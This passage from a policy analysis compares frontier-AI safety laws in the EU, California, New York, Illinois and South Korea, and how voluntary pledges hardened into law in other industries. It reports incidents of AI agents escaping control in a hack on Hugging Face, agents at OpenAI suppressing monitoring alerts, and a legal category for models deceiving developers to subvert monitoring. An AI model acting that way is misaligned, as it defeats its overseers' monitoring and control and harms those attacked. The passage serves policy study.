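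Placing the team in an unwilling company would be harder. Most leading developers have their main laboratories in the United States, where the Commission has no obvious power to station staff. The team would also spend much of its time with unreleased models, which the research exemption may protect. Hungary's proposal would therefore probably need either the companies' consent or a change in the law. The evaluation unit, with a staff of 36, also could not spare many people for it.

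## US state laws and South Korea's AI law

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have also passed laws on severe risks from advanced AI. The EU code prescribes much of what a safety framework must contain, whereas the US states mostly let a company write its own framework and then require the company to follow it. Brookings describes California's law, SB 53, as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability.

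### How California makes a promise binding

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights, but the company mostly decides what that approach is.

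The words "comply with" turn the company's own promises into legal duties. A hypothetical case shows how:

1. A company writes in its framework that outside specialists will spend four weeks testing each new model for help with biological weapons before release.
2. It releases a model after one week of testing.
3. The state can seek a penalty for the broken promise. It does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that four weeks was the right length.
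4. If the company also told the public that it had followed its framework, that may be a second violation, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

According to a California Legislature analysis, the penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, while the EU's maximum is at least 3% of annual revenue for a company of any size.

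This method rewards companies for promising less. A rival that wrote only that it "may consult" outside specialists could skip the testing without breaking its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company could also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its framework. The law requires a justification for any material change but gives the company 30 days to publish it, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after the company has used it. Anthropic's separate compliance document suggests that companies have noticed this incentive.

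The argument for California's approach is that legislators know less than companies do about which tests and safeguards work. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own practices while public bodies check their claims. But SB 53 gives those bodies few ways to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

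| What a company does | Under SB 53 | Under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a promise in its framework | The state can fine it for that alone | The Commission must also show a breach of the AI Act |
| Promises no outside testing | Lawful, if the framework describes its approach | A departure from the code, unless an exception applies |
| Raises a capability threshold | It publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | It explains the change to the AI Office, and the new text must still satisfy the code |
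| Keeps its framework private | The state can fine it | Allowed, apart from a summary if necessary |
| Uses a risky model only internally | The framework must cover it, and the state gets summaries of the risk assessments | Probably outside the rules |

The EU method works better against a company that promises little, while California's works better against one that breaks ambitious promises. If a company's framework says it will halt development at some threshold, continuing past that threshold would break California law, even if the company never meant to release the model. Whether it would also breach the EU code is open to dispute. However, California does not require companies to make such a promise, and a company that expects to reach the threshold can delete the promise from its framework.

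### Publication, internal models and Meta

The promise to publish a safety framework is the Seoul commitment that California has most clearly made law. SB 53 requires companies to publish the framework itself, while the EU code calls for a summary at most. Companies may redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

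The law also covers models that only a company's own staff use, which are the largest gap in the EU code's coverage. By default, companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such models every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential. According to a second California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft of the law would have made the assessments public.

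Meta could refuse to sign the EU code, but it cannot opt out of SB 53 if it meets the law's definitions. Its revenue is well above the law's threshold. Its Llama 3.1 model used only about a third of the computing power required for the law to apply, but Meta has very probably trained a model since then that used enough. If so, the state could fine Meta for violating its safety framework or failing to publish it.

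The number of other companies the law covers is less certain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by an American think tank, cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish their training compute and the law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anthropic has published a compliance framework although it had no model on that list.

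California's law covers a much narrower range of risks than the EU code. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control. The list does not include large-scale manipulation, a risk the EU code requires providers to assess.

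### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They share the basic structure of SB 53, so the table mainly shows where they differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
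| Outside evaluation | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's main addition is speed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has also opened a register of large developers and that the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The more ambitious version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, so a court could have judged a company's conduct against a standard the company had not written. The final text dropped that prohibition and follows California's law much more closely. CSIS calls the loss of whistleblower protections a missed opportunity.

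Illinois adds an outside audit requirement, which California lacks. An auditor can find a broken promise that no journalist or employee has reported. California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's bill lost a similar one after fierce opposition. Audits do less about weak promises, because a company with a vague framework can pass easily if the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed it.

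All three state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants Congress to override them. OpenAI has instead proposed writing the three states' approach into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). That would extend the duties to the whole country, but it could also make them harder to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that Congress may take years to update a law even when most people agree that it should.

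### California's suit against OpenAI

By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog that also grades companies on the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cyber risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated as high risk, without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Because SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, unclear wording can help the company defend itself.

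The Hugging Face break-in in July exposed a different weakness, because state officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed several categories to incidents that cause harm, so those categories did not cover an escape that injured nobody.

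One category of incident must be reported even if it causes no harm. It covers a model that deceives the company to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. That might qualify, but incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot know whether OpenAI reported it. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries in January 2027.

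On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, in the state's first major case about a loss of control. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older, general laws on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's rules on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices and a breach of another statute can count as one.

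Part of the complaint is nevertheless close to the idea behind SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, and then "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 would make such a failure unlawful only if the policy was part of the published framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can instead argue that OpenAI's assurances misled people, whether or not they appeared in the framework. This suggests that even voluntary safety promises, including those made to satisfy the Seoul commitments, carry some legal risk in California.

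The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The fines are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had disclosed. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be far larger.

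OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true of misalignment in general, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI for weeks missed signs that agents were escaping. The court has not ruled on any of these claims.

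The attack has also changed the politics of SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

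### South Korea and Britain

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months later, in December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

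Article 32 resembles Article 55 of the EU AI Act more than the Seoul commitments. It does not require a company to publish a framework, define intolerable risk or stop developing a dangerous model. The two Korean companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Naver and Samsung, probably have no model above the threshold, so Article 32 mainly concerns foreign developers with Korean users.

Enforcement has been deliberately light. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a breach, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, about $20,000. When the Act took effect, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The fine is too small to matter to a leading AI developer, so the Act depends on companies' willingness to cooperate and their concern for their reputation in Korea.

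Britain still appears to have no law on frontier AI. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. A company that breaks its Seoul commitments therefore faces no specific penalty in Britain, which helped negotiate them.

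### How much these laws owe to Seoul

SB 53 does not mention the Seoul commitments in its opening findings or its framework requirements. According to the findings, major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, though some report too little. The Seoul commitments had helped to spread that practice. Several of the law's ten subjects also match the Seoul text, including thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and the use of outsiders.

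But state senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, before the summit, and it would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. Wiener wrote SB 53 after the veto. The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

CSIS attributes the resemblance between American and European rules to "coevolution", in which the same companies, experts and campaign groups helped draft several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 before working on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the code and co-wrote the report that SB 53 draws on. This explanation fits the dates better than the idea that the rules derive from the Seoul commitments, although the commitments were one of the texts these people had in common.

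None of the new laws includes the promise to stop. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but CSIS found no such requirement in any of the later state bills it compared. SB 53 does not generally require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use, unless the company's own framework does.

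## How voluntary pledges became law in other technologies

Governments often regulate an industry some years after it makes a voluntary promise, but this does not prove that the promise led to the law. Carmakers, online platforms and genetic engineers all made promises before binding rules arrived, and the rules became binding for a different reason in each case. Their histories help in judging how much the Seoul commitments contributed to the EU code.

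### A step, a substitute or a rival

Legal scholars have mostly treated soft law as a step towards hard law or as an alternative to it. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argued that governments and companies also use soft law as a rival to hard law.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, as summarised by Shaffer and Pollack, described three routes to stronger agreements. Governments can agree on a binding but general framework and add detail later. A small group can make an agreement and then admit more members. Or a non-binding text can lead to binding commitments, which is what people usually mean when they say a pledge hardened.

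Abbott and Snidal also wrote in 2000 that soft law is sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but often preferable on its own terms. The parties can agree on it faster, revise it as they learn, and promise more than they would if they feared enforcement. The lack of enforcement may explain why companies in Seoul promised, without exceptions, not to develop a model they could not make safe enough.

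Voluntary pledges can also delay laws that people need. Quandt (2010), in *Voluntary approaches in climate policy*, warned that voluntary approaches tend to weaken or postpone effective legislation. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that companies can use soft law to look responsible while changing little, but thought that AI was developing too fast for anything else. Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time unless a disaster occurred. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act less than five years later, although no such disaster had occurred.

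Marchant also suggested that soft law could be enforced indirectly by insurers, scientific journals, research funders and authorities that police deceptive business practices. California's suit against OpenAI is an example of the last, since it relies partly on the company's public assurances about safety.

In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant describe a database of 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. Only about 30% publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation, even though an internal committee is enough to count. The Seoul commitments would probably meet this standard, because they require companies to assign responsibility for keeping them.

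Shaffer and Pollack illustrate rivalry with a trade dispute. The EU wanted to restrict genetically modified food, but World Trade Organization law limited its ability to do so. It therefore pressed for non-binding international food standards that favoured precaution, hoping to influence how the organisation's judges applied the binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack expect such tactics mainly when powerful governments disagree about who should bear the burdens of a policy. They also expect that once a non-binding text may have legal consequences, the parties will bargain over it more strategically, and it will lose some of the openness that made it useful.

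The legal scholar Kal Raustiala distinguishes compliance with a rule from the rule's effectiveness. A company complies if its conduct matches the rule, even if it would have acted the same way anyway. A rule is effective if it changes what the company does, even if the company still falls short of it.

### Carmakers and a missed target

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. DieselNet's *EU* gives the 1995 average as 186 grams, so the promise meant a cut of about a quarter. Japanese and Korean manufacturers soon made the same promise for 2009.

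*Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) uses the archives of PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, to study the negotiations over the carmakers' voluntary pledge. The companies accepted the pledge as a lesser evil than a directive, which the European Parliament could have tightened. But strict rules were not certain, because national governments had already rejected two proposals for emissions-based taxes. It is therefore hard to say whether the pledge delayed a law or filled a gap that would have existed anyway. The archives also give the carmakers' side, and the EU's own records of the talks are still closed.

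Some earlier national pledges required little improvement. A company that chooses its own target has an obvious reason to choose one it has nearly met. In 1996, PSA's cars emitted an average of 153.3 grams of CO2 per kilometre, and the company promised the French government that it would reach 150 by 2005.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the European pledge came with official monitoring. IEEP's *CO2 from passenger cars* (2022) explains that the EU set up a scheme in 2000 to check whether manufacturers were keeping their promises. According to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010), ACEA's average in 2008 was 153.4 grams. Its members had cut about 33 of the 46 grams they had promised. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers also missed their target, though by less than four grams.

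In Raustiala's terms, the carmakers did not comply with their pledge, but it may still have had some effect. Average emissions fell by about 3 grams a year between 1995 and 2000. ACEA's average then fell by only 1.6 grams a year until 2006, but by almost 5 grams a year over the next three years. The Commission proposed binding limits in February 2007, so the threat of a law may have reduced emissions more than the pledge did. However, Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 to record oil prices and new taxes as well as to the coming regulation. The recession and government scrappage schemes then shifted sales towards smaller cars.

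The missed target was the main cause of the law. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, writes that by 2006 the industry was clearly going to fail, and that this inspired the binding limits. In October that year the environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, said he had lost faith in the voluntary approach. The carmakers were using the pledge to postpone a law. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, another campaign group, ACEA opposed legislation by arguing that the agreement ran until 2008 and the final results were not yet available.

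The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams for new cars, which was stricter than the pledge but weaker than the EU's original aim. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The target covered 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015, seven years after the pledge's deadline. DW's *EU Climate Goals Cut* (2007) reports that Dimas had wanted 120 grams by 2012, but that the industry, especially in Germany, had won a weaker limit.

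The law also charged manufacturers €5 per car for the first gram above their target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. Volkswagen's main brand sold 1.6 million cars in 2009, with average emissions of 150.7 grams against an eventual target of about 131 grams. If the full rules had already applied, it would have owed about €1,630 per car, or €2.6 billion in total, before using any of the law's allowances.

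The carmakers' failure to meet their pledge led to a law because officials could measure it against a numerical target. The deadline for publishing a framework is the only target in the Seoul commitments that outsiders can check as easily.

### Online platforms and a law in preparation

The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 as self-regulation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it that October. Russian interference in the 2016 American election and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data had increased the pressure on them, and the Commission had warned that it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory.

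In September 2020 the Commission found that companies were applying the EU's code of practice on disinformation inconsistently and lacked shared definitions. Three months later it proposed the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. In June 2022, 34 organisations signed a strengthened code with 44 commitments and 128 measures, and the EU adopted the act that October. In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators recognised the code as a code of conduct under the act, with effect from 1 July.

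Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors must now check whether a very large platform keeps the commitments it has signed. The Commission can also treat adherence to the code as evidence that a platform is reducing its risks. Breaking the code is not in itself illegal, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it finds that the platform has failed in its legal duties. The EU code for AI has a similar relationship to the AI Act.

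Poor results under the first code gave the Commission a reason to act, but the code gained legal weight because officials were preparing a law they could attach it to. The earlier scandals help explain why the code existed.

Some platforms withdrew from commitments as the code gained legal weight. Twitter left the code entirely in May 2023, three months before the act's main duties began to apply to it. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the act's framework. Google had not used fact-checks to rank its search results, so withdrawing required little change in practice.

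Shaffer and Pollack would expect this strategic behaviour, though legal weight was not the only possible reason for it. That same month, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, where the act does not apply. American politics had changed, and platforms had less to gain from promising to police disinformation.

A platform that left the code was still bound by the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Act. The case concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not X's departure from the code.

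The AI code makes it harder for companies to withdraw from some commitments while keeping others. Platforms could sign individual commitments on disinformation, but an AI company must accept or reject a whole chapter, so it cannot sign the safety chapter without agreeing to outside evaluation.

### Genetic engineering and a funder's conditions

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the dangers better. Scientists largely agreed, and at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 they discussed how to resume the work safely. Marchant credits that meeting with pioneering soft-law governance of technology.

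In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that matched types of experiment to four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary laboratory) to P4 (a sealed one), and prohibited some experiments altogether. Laboratories that received NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing it. The NIH did withdraw some funding from the researcher Martin Cline after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

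The NIH could attach conditions to its grants without a new statute. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have applied to everyone, but passed none. The guidelines were a step towards binding rules for universities, but for companies they worked more like a substitute for legislation, since a company that used only its own money could choose whether to follow them. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required every laboratory there to follow the guidelines.

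The change came about because scientists raised the alarm themselves and the NIH, which funded many of them, could act quickly. No missed target or serious accident prompted it. The NIH could also correct its rules quickly because it didn't need Congress to amend a law. It relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1978, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

Grant conditions would be much less effective against leading AI developers, which get most of their money from investors and customers. These developers resemble the biotechnology companies that the NIH could not bind through grant conditions. Governments have some influence over them by buying their products, and the EU has more because it can restrict access to its market. But the EU needs a law to restrict that access, so this leverage cannot replace a law as grant conditions did.

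### What made the difference after Seoul

The same four possible causes can be compared for the path from Seoul to the EU code.

| Possible cause | Cars | Disinformation | Recombinant DNA | Seoul to the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed target | Main cause | Contributed, through the 2020 review | No | No, because drafting began before the deadline |
| Law already waiting | No | Main cause | No, because Congress passed none | Main cause |
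| Scandal | No | Helped to prompt the original code | No | No, because the Hugging Face break-in came a year after the code |
| Funder's leverage | No | No | Main cause | No |

At least eight of the twenty signatories missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. Negotiators had agreed on the EU's legal duty 14 months earlier, so the missed deadline could not have caused it. It may have mattered more in California, where the legislature found in SB 53 that some developers report too little about their safety work.

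The dates fit one of Abbott and Snidal's other routes better than the usual story of a pledge becoming law. The EU began with a binding but general framework, the AI Act, and added detail through the code. Shaffer and Pollack quote the legal scholar Christine Chinkin's term for such texts, "elaborative soft law", meaning guidance on how to interpret or apply an existing law.

The closest precedent is disinformation, where the companies' own code gained legal weight. But the EU never gave the Seoul text any legal status, and the drafters of the AI code wrote a new document that borrowed from it. Comparing the two texts can therefore show which of the Seoul commitments the drafters kept, but not why they kept them.

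### The case that the pledge hardened

People who think the pledge hardened into law can argue that it supplied some of the content the AI Act needed, both in its own wording and in the nine further company frameworks that the drafters could draw on. That is a stronger argument than claiming that the pledge created the Act.

The car pledge had a similar effect, which shows that even a failed pledge can leave behind methods and data that make a law easier to write. The monitoring scheme that the EU created to check the carmakers' promises also provided the measurements for the 2009 regulation, which says that it builds on "a well-established process".

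It is harder to tell how much of this would have happened without Seoul, and comparing signatories with other companies helps little. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and had published no framework by June 2026, which is consistent with signing having made a difference. But none of the three Chinese signatories had published one either, so nationality or commercial circumstances could explain the result just as well. Several Western companies also had a reason to prepare for the AI Act whether or not they had made a pledge.

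The timing fits the argument that the pledge hardened into law, but the evidence that one led to the other is weaker, because the Act and the pledge were influencing the same companies at the same time.

### The case that the pledge was diluted

Critics can point out that the EU did worse with the Seoul commitments than with the carmakers' pledge on emissions. Its 2009 regulation required average emissions of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, lower than the 140 carmakers had promised, but the AI code requires less than the Seoul commitments on the two subjects where they were most direct: publishing frameworks and not developing dangerous models.

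A measurable target may have protected the carmakers' promise from being weakened in this way. If the Commission had proposed a limit of 150 grams, the law would clearly have been weaker than the pledge. But few people would notice the difference between promising not to develop a model "at all" and promising to proceed only if risks are acceptable.

Some evidence also suggests that legal weight discourages ambitious promises. Google dropped its fact-checking commitments just before the disinformation code changed status. xAI and Google DeepMind made their safety frameworks vaguer within weeks of the AI code's publication, though neither cited legal risk as the reason.

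The strongest evidence for the rival account, in which someone uses a non-binding text to weaken a binding one, is that the drafters cited the Seoul commitments to reassure companies about outside involvement. This evidence is weak, because the drafters were only clarifying a measure.

The argument that law dilutes voluntary pledges is right about the wording but can exaggerate the practical loss. Few signatories had written a firm promise to stop into their own rules. Suppose companies would keep a strict but unenforceable promise one time in five, and a promise half as strict but backed by fines four times in five. The second promise would provide twice as much protection. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows how a law can be worded more weakly than a pledge and still make people safer. This reasoning does not apply to publishing frameworks, because most companies were already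 doing that.

### The case that the law would have come anyway

The simplest argument against Seoul's influence is that the EU had agreed on the legal duty five months before the summit, and the AI Act called for a code. The drafters could also have copied Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier frameworks, or the much older methods used in aviation and nuclear power.

The code's content also suggests that the Seoul pledge was not its main influence. The code is most precise on incident reports and security, which the pledge omitted or covered only in general terms, and vaguer on publication and stopping development, where the pledge was strongest.

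The AI Act explains this pattern better than the Seoul pledge does. The Act expressly requires incident reports and cybersecurity, but not published frameworks, and it exempts research before release. The code's drafters could demand the most where the law already supported them, regardless of what companies had said in Seoul.

Britain is a partial comparison because it helped broker the pledge but had no law ready to follow it. Two and a half years later, it still appears to have no statute on frontier AI, which suggests that the pledge alone was not enough to produce one. The lack of a statute does not prove that the pledge prevented one, since Britain also changed government and delayed its legislative plans for other reasons.

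The argument that the EU would have imposed legal duties and produced a code without the Seoul commitments is therefore convincing. It is less convincing that every detail would have been the same, because the drafters would probably have had fewer company frameworks to cite and might have had to concede more.
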